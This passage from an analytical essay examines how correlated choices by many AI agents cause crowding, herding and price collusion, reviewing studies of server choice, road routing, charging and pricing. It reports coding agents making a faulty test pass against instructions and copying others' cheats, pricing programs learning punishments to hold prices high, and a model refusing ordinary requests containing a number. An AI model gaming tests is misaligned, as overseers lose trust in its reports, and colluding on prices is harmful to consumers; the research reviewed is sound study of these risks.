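As N grows, n approaches 1/r. With r = 0.3, a million agents vary like about 3.3 independent ones.

| Number of agents | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
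| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 3.3 |

If a million independent agents each act half the time, the share acting has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. If the correlation between each pair of agents is r = 0.3, the standard deviation is 27 points. Even r = 0.001, which nobody would notice by watching two agents, raises it to 1.6 points. A weak correlation can therefore matter a great deal to a server or market used by very many agents.

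*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged how two sentences were related in 1,000 cases, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent predicted for independent judges and 71.8 per cent for the best single model. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

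Copies of a single model can provide even less independent information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings from the same model are equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, doubling the ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

The value of r depends on which situations the data cover. Suppose all copies read the same news and act with probability 0.9 on good days and 0.1 on bad days, which are equally common. On any one day their random choices are independent, so r is zero. Over many days, the acting probability has a variance of 0.16 and a single choice has a variance of 0.25, so r is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) similarly notes that agents can safely share a random policy if their draws are independent,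 but that similar deterministic reasoning about the same history makes their choices correlate. An experimenter who repeats one prompt many times will miss correlation that appears only when the situation varies.

An average correlation can also hide a cluster. If ten of 100 agents are identical and the other 90 are independent, the formula gives an effective number of 53. Kohli's alternative divides the number of agents by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures the strongest pattern the agents share. Here it gives 10. The 53 is correct for the variance of the total, while the 10 is a warning that one group of agents moves together. For Kohli's nine judges, the two methods nearly agreed, at 2.18 and 2.16.

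Neither r nor the effective number measures how often extreme events happen. Suppose that in two large populations each agent acts 30 per cent of the time and r is 0.3. In the first, each agent follows a common signal with probability 0.55 and otherwise decides for itself, so about 68 per cent of agents act when the signal is to act and 14 per cent when it is not. In the second, all the agents follow the signal in 30 per cent of rounds and decide for themselves in the rest, so they all act together in 9 per cent of rounds. The effective number is 3.3 in both populations, but a server that fails at 80 per cent participation would fail only in the second.

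### Separating justified reactions from the rest

Agents can have a good reason to act alike. If a share trades at $100 and reliable information puts its value at $120, every competent trader should buy. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this justified reaction before measuring similarity. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then fitted a straight line for each model relating its trades to the gap. Finally, they correlated the residuals, the parts of the trades that the line does not explain, for every pair of models.

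The variance of one model's residual was 0.021, and averaging over a very large group would reduce it only to 0.010. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48 between the models' residuals, so averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance no more than averaging about 2.1 independent ones.

Residual correlation also rose with capability. Ross and colleagues regressed each pair's correlation on the pair's average capability and on whether the two models shared a provider. Capability was a strong predictor whether they measured it by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers (p = 0.001), or by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001). A shared provider had no significant effect in either case (p = 0.39 and 0.28).

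These p-values assume that the 21 pairs are independent, but each of the seven models appears in six pairs. One unusual model can therefore shift more than a quarter of the data, so the evidence for the capability effect is weaker than it looks. A fairer test would reassign the seven capability scores among the models in all 5,040 possible orders and count how often a relationship at least this strong appears.

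The provider result is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three same-company pairs. Comparing those three with the 18 cross-company pairs would miss anything but a large effect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found substantially higher error correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. They also found higher correlation between more accurate models, which supports the capability result. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, yet the three most correlated pairs were all cross-company. A buyer who switches to another company's model can probably expect somewhat less correlation on average, but should measure the particular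 pair.

Two choices in the method affect the figure of 0.48. The line is fitted only to the price gap, so the residual still includes any sensible reaction the agents share to the trend or to analysts' views. Averaging five answers removes random variation that would make individual agents differ, so single trades by these models would be less correlated than the averages.

Hashemi and colleagues found the opposite relationship between capability and herding. Across their 13 models, those that scored higher on a general intelligence index departed less from their independent choices when they could see popularity counts. The two findings are compatible if better models start out more alike but follow the crowd less. If so, upgrading a population of agents could reduce imitation while raising baseline similarity.

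Ross and colleagues then simulated a market to test how the correlation affects prices. Traders running one language model shared the market with noise traders, which buy and sell at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The researchers ran the simulation separately for three models and measured tracking error, the average distance between price and true value. Tracking error fell steadily as language-model traders replaced noise traders. With only language-model traders, it was between about 1.3 and 2.1, and it was lowest for the model that traded most aggressively on the gap between price and true value.

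In a second set of simulations, every trader read eight pieces of commentary in each round. When the commentary was generic and pointed in mixed directions, the language-model traders still tracked value better than noise traders. When all eight pieces falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, tracking error rose with the share of language-model traders. When every trader was a language model, the error was five to seven times as high as in a market of only noise traders. Between 42 and 68 per cent of the models' orders moved the price towards the true value under the false commentary, compared with 100 per cent under the generic commentary.

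The simulations show that the same traders can steady a market or disrupt it depending on what they all read. They are weaker evidence about the effect of sharing a model, because all the traders in each market used the same one, and traders using different models might have accepted the commentary too. There were only three runs per condition, in a simple market with one asset. The results also describe how accurate prices were, whereas a payoff curve would need the traders' profits at each level of adoption.

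### Imitation of broken rules

The strongest experimental evidence for imitation concerns coding agents that break a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

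In most of the other experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which often showed whether the automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The teams in this comparison seem to have produced the records themselves, so it probably mixes imitation with the effect of a shared input. Teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that led one agent to cheat was likely to lead the next to do the same.

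Vaid removed that ambiguity by planting the records. Adding one accepted cheat to a record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. With three, the rates were 100, 94 and 68 per cent. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues for measuring such responses directly, since they can help predict how a whole population will behave.

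Agents responded to how a cheat was labelled as well as to the cheat itself. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 per cent did so when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Some agents cheated without any example to copy. With an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 30 of 68 did so when the prompt explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Similar behaviour across a team can therefore start from a common prompt and only later spread by imitation.

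Changing the model made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

To see how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each contained one planted agent that always cheated, 64 planted honest agents and 191 live ones. Each live agent saw the code six neighbours had written in the previous round, without labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

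The planted cheater cannot explain most of the initial 11 per cent, because at most six of the 191 live agents (3 per cent) could see its code. Seeing others fail may have prompted some of the initial cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none when the record was empty. The later rise fits imitation better, but the evidence comes from 12 networks on two problems, not thousands of independent trials.

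Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating. In the networks, they held it to 12 per cent after three rounds. In teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the record had already marked it as accepted.

Cheating passed the automatic check no matter how many agents did it, so its payoff did not depend on the adoption share. It spread anyway, because agents learned from the record that cheating was possible and apparently tolerated. Rapid spread from one agent to the next is therefore not evidence of a tipping share.

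### Choosing a measure

Raw agreement, the proportion of cases in which two agents do the same thing, is the simplest measure and can be calculated without deciding what they should have done. It also detects habits that never vary. When nine agents nearly always pick the larger server, their agreement is close to 100 per cent, but their choices vary so little that a correlation is uninformative or undefined.

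Raw agreement is a weak measure because competent agents often agree simply by being right. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, will agree 82 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore counted only the questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. This method requires a known right answer, which often doesn't exist when agents set a price or choose a server. It also misses harm from correct answers, such as the congestion that results when every agent correctly identifies the faster road and takes it.

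Differences in question difficulty can also make independent models look related. Suppose two models answer every easy question correctly and 40 per cent of hard ones, and half the questions are easy. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts 58 per cent agreement. They agree 76 per cent of the time, even though neither model's answers affect the other's.

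Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two sets of benchmark results, one with 72 models and the other with 451. Once they allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they had inferred difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

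An outside measure of difficulty avoids some of this trouble. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people who labelled each case disagreed, and found that it explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5 per cent with a finer scale. Where no such measure exists, Jo and colleagues recommend choosing several defensible baselines on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

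Correlated residuals suit actions that vary in size, such as trading and pricing. They require a model of the justified response, and errors in that model can create or hide correlation. Subtracting each agent's average also removes any constant bias, so traders that all buy ten shares too many in every scenario would show no residual correlation from that bias.

All three measures describe only the situations in the data. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that trading agents can make different forecasts in normal times while having similar internal representations of the market, and that this similarity limits how far they can disagree under stress. Their argument is theoretical so far, but it is a good reason to include rare and extreme inputs in any test. They also propose comparing the agents' internal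 representations directly, which requires access that an outside tester may not have.

A high correlation can also mean that all the agents are right. When the traders in Ross and colleagues' study had accurate information, they all traded in the same direction and the price moved closer to the true value. Anyone reporting a correlation should therefore also report an outcome, such as tracking error, failed jobs or wrong answers.

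## When a choice loses value as more agents make it

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. An evening there is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. People can't consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. They go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay at home if they expect more.

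Suppose everyone uses the same forecasting method, and it is the best one available. If it predicts that 40 people will go, all 100 go, and if it predicts 80, nobody does. The forecast misses by more than 40 people every week, and switching everyone to a better method doesn't help, because its forecasts fail in the same way. A good forecast helps a person only while most of the others act on something else. Traders who all discover the same profitable trade have a similar problem.

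Arthur simulated the bar with people who reason differently. Each got a random handful of simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. When most of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, few people went, so rules that predicted low attendance began to look accurate and came back into use.

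This correction needs a variety of rules. Arthur notes that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. Copies of one AI model may have the same rules and the same attendance history. The most accurate rule would then be the same for all of them, and attendance would jump between 0 and 100.

Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to what is now known as the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win a point. Players see only which side won in the last few rounds. Each player has a few strategies and uses the one that would have scored best so far. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win. If 600 choose one side, 401 win, and another 99 could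 have joined them without making their side the majority. Larger swings around an even split therefore waste more possible wins.

Challet and Zhang also let the game evolve by regularly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. The swings shrank when copying sometimes changed one of the strategies. Perfect copying filled the population with clones, and the result was "tremendous waste". The clones could still make different choices, because each kept its own record of how its strategies had performed, but they varied too little to keep the two sides balanced.

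### How well coin flips do

Independent agents also crowd one another by chance, so an experiment needs a baseline. Suppose three agents share a system with room for one, and each uses it with probability 1/3, so on average one agent uses it.

| Agents that go | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/27 | The place stays empty |
| 1 | 12/27 | The place is full |
| 2 | 6/27 | Overload |
| 3 | 1/27 | Overload |

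The system overloads in 7 of 27 rounds. If the three agents are copies that all follow a single draw with the same odds, they overload it in 9 rounds of 27 and leave it empty in the other 18. The overload rate rises only from 26 to 33 per cent, but there is never a round in which exactly one agent goes, so an experimenter who counts only overloads will miss most of the harm.

A designer can reduce overloads by making agents go less often, at the cost of more empty rounds, but agents that pursue their own payoffs may go more often. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, by Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson, an agent scores 1 if it goes and there is room, or if it stays away from an overload, and loses 1 otherwise. If each of the other two agents goes with probability p, going wins with probability (1 − p)² and staying away wins with probability p². These probabilities are equal at p = 1/2, where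 the system overloads in half of all rounds. The 25.9 per cent baseline is therefore a designer's target, and self-interested agents that all go with the same probability would exceed it.

### Sixteen jobs, two servers and an old report

The nine agents that crowded onto the larger of two servers were in the last stage of an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. The experiment began with 16 agents, each with one job to finish within four rounds. In each round an agent could request server A, request server B or wait. Server B could handle two jobs in every round. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered and could handle six jobs per round. All the agents read the same status report, which was two rounds old, so it showed server A as working while it was down, and as down after it had recovered.

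An agent first had to discover that server A had recovered. In one version, the researchers' code sent every agent to B for two rounds, which left 12 agents with unfinished jobs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions under the basic instructions or with a reminder of the rules. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A could recover and would stay up if it did. Hardly any agents tried A even then if they received a compact status report, but 58 per cent of the Luna agents and 99 per cent of the Haiku agents did when a longer report dated each server's figures separately. Luna's groups completed 7.5 jobs in that round, while Haiku's completed only 6.1 because nearly all the Haiku agents went to A together.

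In the next version, the code sent one agent to A, where its job succeeded, and the researchers either shared a record of the success or withheld it. Nine agents remained for the final round. Among agents that knew A could recover, sharing the record raised the proportion choosing A by 68.5 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. Missed deadlines fell from 34 to 14 per cent for Luna and from 30 to 19 per cent for Haiku. The record was accurate and helped, but it gave every agent the same reason to choose the same server.

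If m agents request A and the other 9 − m request B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2).

| How the nine agents choose | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| All choose A | 6 |
| Each chooses A with probability 0.81 | 7.29 on average |
| Each chooses A with probability 0.74 | 7.40 on average |
| Seven go to A and two to B by plan | 8 |

The best independent randomisation falls short of eight because it sends exactly six or seven agents to A only about 54 per cent of the time. If each agent chooses A with probability 0.81, its chance of success is the same at either server, so self-interested agents that knew the capacities would settle on this probability if they all randomised alike. Selfishness therefore accounts for only about 0.1 of the lost jobs. The other 1.3 are lost because the agents are almost certain to choose A.

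Ezaki and colleagues repeated the final round 24 times with each of five models. After the researchers shared the record, groups running Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 completed between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs on average. Groups running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead crowded the smaller server, sending it 147 of 216 requests, and completed an average of 4.88 jobs. Groups running all five models left capacity unused and fell short of the 7.40 jobs they could have averaged by using a suitably weighted coin to choose servers.

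The most informative test changed only who received which prompt. The researchers drew 24 random numbers and put one in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. All nine agents in a group had the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Across the 24 groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts.

| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
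|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when the number was the same and 158 when the numbers differed, so its overall preference hardly changed. The gain came from agents in the same group making different choices. This is strong evidence that a shared input can cause crowding, because the model, the prompts and the average behaviour were all held constant. But using different numbers doesn't work for every model. Haiku chose A whatever the number, and Luna improved only to 6.17 jobs. In a separate test, Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

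Crowding did no harm when agents had time to recover. Given a second round to retry, Haiku's agents still all chose A, but every job finished. Retrying doesn't always fix crowding, though. In a version where A worked throughout, the researchers showed Luna's agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents went to A, the ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all moved back to A. Without the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

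### One warning, one identifier

The same researchers had already found this kind of reversal with commuters. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* describes 60 rounds of the earlier game, in which 50 agents running GPT-5.4 Mini chose between two identical roads. Travel times would have averaged 60 minutes if the agents had split evenly. When the agents knew only their own past journeys, almost all of them changed roads every morning, and the average was 96 minutes. A daily report of both roads' travel times reduced the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road reduced it to 64.

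The researchers then added one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch. About 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, and the average travel time rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the busy road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The agents apparently avoided the quieter road because they expected the others to take it. In ten populations that the researchers ran for 100 rounds, the crowding never cleared. Warning only some of the agents did much less harm. In groups of 20, the average was 65 minutes when five agents were warned and the rest received travel times, and 95 minutes when all 20 were warned.

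Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people made a habit of following the tip and others of avoiding it, so the roads stayed roughly balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so the agents' users would have borne most of the delay.

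How bad the crowding gets depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 Mini reason before answering reduced the damage, but agents running GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning at its default level, crowded onto one road after the tip alone. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

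An input unrelated to the task can align agents' choices. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents tried to get one third of the group to take part in an activity. The loss was the squared difference between the fraction that took part and 1/3. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long random number of the kind software attaches to records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to use it as a source of randomness, taking part if the number fell in the lowest third of its range.

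This works if each agent has its own identifier. Four independent choices give an average loss of (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or 0.056, and the observed losses were between 0.041 and 0.051. When the four agents shared one identifier, 91 per cent of Sol's groups and 88 per cent of Gemini's were unanimous, and the losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19. Both losses were higher than the 0.111 that would have resulted if no agent had ever taken part. The average participation rate was still about right, so checking that rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

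Giving each agent a separate identifier can fail too. A common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created together start with the same digits. Those digits currently put the whole number near the bottom of its range, and more than 90 per cent of agents took part. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61 per cent of Sol's groups and 69 per cent of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18 and 40 per cent expected by chance.

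### Whether better models crowd more

Where crowding matters, an advantage from running a better model can itself disappear as others adopt the model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, calculated when this happens in a minority game with two kinds of agent. Ordinary agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε. Agents running a stronger model detect the lean and choose the opposite side with probability q. If the strong agents' share is f, the average net vote for the ordinary agents' side is

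2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While this is positive, the strong agents are in the minority and win. It reaches zero when f equals

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* is 0.25. Above that share, the strong agents themselves form the crowd, and they lose to the weaker ones if they all keep following the same rule. Greater reliability lowers the share at which this reversal happens, so f* falls to 0.17 when q = 1. Strong agents could keep a small advantage by randomising, but they would have to randomise more as their share grows, so a fixed amount of randomness only postpones the reversal.

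Chong and colleagues tested the prediction with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. They estimate that the advantage vanished at a Pro share of 0.13, close to the 0.14 that the formula predicts from the agents' measured behaviour. But 0.13 falls between one agent and two out of 11, and the prediction's 95 per cent range runs from 0.07 to 0.25, so the agreement is weak support for the formula. The reversal with six Pro agents is easier to believe, but it may have little to do with skill, because a control rule that ignored the other agents' lean also produced it.

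Mori and Johnson compared larger and smaller models in groups of four agents sharing a system with room for two. Groups running larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for groups running smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). Four independent agents that each use it half the time would overload it in 31.25 per cent of rounds.

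That baseline is demanding because the prompt told agents to maximise their own payoffs, which gives them a reason to go more than half the time. If the others go half the time, an agent wins half the time by going and only one time in eight by staying away. The two choices have the same expected payoff when each agent goes about 65 per cent of the time, which overloads the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to self-interested agents choosing at random with that probability, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

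The 19-point gap between larger and smaller models is hard to interpret because the 43 runs also varied the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that either could have affected the comparison. With three agents and room for one, groups of larger models overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds when prompted to be cautious and 89 per cent when prompted to be optimistic, so a modest difference in the mix of personalities could produce the whole gap.

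Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload in this game requires at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent means the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models in a cluster that averages 21 per cent. Unless the figures come from different runs, one of them must be wrong.

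In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) also varied scarcity, giving the system room for between one and six of its seven agents. The agents ran small models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model received recent attendance as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. Separate code that knew the capacity converted this prediction into a probability of going, then used that probability to decide at random whether the agent went.

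Johnson compared five levels of agent sophistication. At the lowest, agents flipped independent coins. Higher levels added learning, different models and finally the ability to sense similar agents and form groups with them. The coin-flippers had the fewest overloads when there was room for less than about half the agents, while the two most sophisticated levels had almost none when there was room for more than about 60 per cent.

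Group sizes explain the crossing. At the highest level, the agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner. Either group alone overloads a system with room for two, but a group plus the loner fits in a system with room for four. In a check with 15 agents, the ability to form groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six and increased them by 8.9 points when there was room for ten.

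Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap software on all the cars. The experiment doesn't support this, because the coin-flippers that beat the sophisticated agents under scarcity were a mathematical baseline, not cheap models. Each coin-flipper sought the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, which requires knowing in advance how scarce the resource is.

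Their success under abundance is also doubtful. With room for six of seven agents, the coin-flippers aim for six on average and overload the system whenever all seven go, which happens 34 per cent of the time. The agents that form groups avoid this largely because only three or four of them go, leaving places empty. Whether that is better depends on how much worse an overload is than an idle place.

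Johnson also reports that some agents profit while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that acted on their model's prediction won in 84 per cent of rounds at the highest level, although the system was overloaded in 92 per cent. The payoff rule also rewards agents for staying away during an overload, so at least 76 of those 84 percentage points came from agents that stayed away and got nothing from the resource.

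### What such small groups can show

Small groups are good for finding causes. Regrouping the same prompts among nine agents was enough to show that a shared number aligns their choices. Some real-world uses also involve only a small group. Johnson's examples are cars approaching a junction and devices sharing a wireless channel in a hospital ward, which he puts at roughly three to 15 agents.

They are much weaker evidence of how often a large population would overload the system, because chance averages out among many independent agents but not among copies. Suppose there is room for a third of the agents and each goes with probability 1/4. Three independent agents overload the system in 16 per cent of rounds, while 300 do so in fewer than one round in a thousand. Copies that share a single random draw all go or all stay away, so they overload it in 25 per cent of rounds at either size.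 A three-agent experiment would therefore make copies look only slightly worse than independent agents, even though the difference could be much larger in a large population.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable at 12 visitors. The agents could message others nearby and had no assigned task. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. Agents in the bar were less likely to stay put when it was crowded, but many remained. They seem to have valued the company, so the slight overcrowding may not have been a failure to coordinate.

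### Cheap electricity and a new peak

Many electric car owners schedule charging through an app, and some apps automatically favour the cheapest hours, so a single price schedule can start many chargers together. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 202 cars in Alberta, Canada, to three groups. Owners of 70 cars received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, a discount of about 19 per cent, for charging at home between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Owners of another 70 received the same reward at any hour but let software adjust when their cars charged. The remaining 62 stayed on a flat rate.

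Few streets have many electric cars yet, so the researchers assigned the cars in groups of ten to imaginary transformers, the equipment that supplies a few homes. They added the typical demand of ten households and recorded when the total exceeded a limit of 12 to 24 kilowatts. One home charger can draw 5 to 12 kilowatts, so two or three running at once could push the total over the limit.

The discount moved charging out of the evening peak, as intended, but created a larger peak in the cheap hours. The load exceeded the transformers' limits more than twice as often as it had in peak hours before the experiment. Managed charging, in which the software made cars on the same transformer take turns, reduced overloads in peak hours without creating a new peak.

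People who go to a crowded bar in the El Farol problem have a bad evening and may stay at home next time. Drivers, by contrast, get the full discount however many others are charging, while the crowding adds to the network's costs and eventually to everyone's bills. Each driver's own payoff curve is flat, so experience gives them no reason to spread out. Bailey and colleagues expect prices that change every hour to concentrate charging in even fewer cheap hours. To spread the load, neighbours' chargers need different start times, set by a method such as a managed schedule or a random delay.

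The experiment recorded real charging behaviour but calculated the overloads. Transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods, so overloads would more often speed up wear than cause an immediate power cut. Managed charging may also be harder to sustain than the results suggest. Drivers who stayed in the programme overrode fewer than 1 per cent of its interventions, but 20 of the 70 managed cars left before the end, compared with nine in the discount group. Software problems that mainly affected the managed group probably explain part of the difference.

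## When a choice pays only if others make it too

Drivers who crowd into the cheap charging hours would do better as a group if they spread out. Sellers who want high prices, like the kettle shops, instead have to raise their prices together. Even then, each can gain by slightly undercutting the others, so high prices last only if something makes undercutting unprofitable.

### How punishment holds a price up

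Suppose two shops buy the same kettle for $20 and share 100 customers a day. Customers buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. At $30, each shop earns $500 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $29 takes all the customers and earns $900 a day until its rival responds. If the rival starts a price war in which both charge $25, each earns $250 a day while it lasts.

Whether the cut pays depends largely on how quickly the rival notices it. After one day the cutter is $400 ahead, which two days of price war would erase. After a week the cutter is $2,800 ahead, which would take twelve days to erase. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the cutter gains only about $17 before the price war starts. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give the same reason for expecting fast pricing software to help sellers keep prices high.

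Punishment also changes the payoff curve. Without punishment, a shop does better by undercutting a rival that charges $30 and by matching one that charges $25, so charging $30 never pays. A shop that charges $30 and punishes every price cut does well against a rival that does the same but loses sales to one that always charges $25, so the behaviour now has a tipping share.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can discover such punishments by themselves. Two simulated sellers repeatedly chose among 15 prices at the same time. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every action in every situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, which gives 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated the score of the price it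 had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices mostly at random at first, then relied more and more on their scores.

Punishment affects the score through the term with δ. A price cut brings a high profit straight away, but the rival then sees the cut. If the rival tends to respond with a low price, the best score available after the cut is low. After enough trials, the score for cutting falls below the score for leaving the price alone.

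The programs ended up earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competing sellers. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

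Two controls support this explanation. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish, and they earned only slightly more than the coarse list of prices alone would produce. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the extra profit fell to 16 per cent of the cartel's. The result also passes the one-agent test. In a representative set of 1,000 sessions, a program that switched to the best reply to its rival would have gained only about 0.2 per cent on average.

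The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the programs learned so slowly. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about 19 months at one round a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, though. The extra profit shrank as the researchers added sellers, but it was still substantial with three or four.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, so software can track every rival's prices and economists can study the results. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so they had to infer adoption from how each station set its prices.

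Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, describe how the team inferred which stations had adopted the software. For each station, the team looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures: how often the price changed in a day, how quickly it followed rivals' prices, how it responded to crude oil price shocks, and how it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

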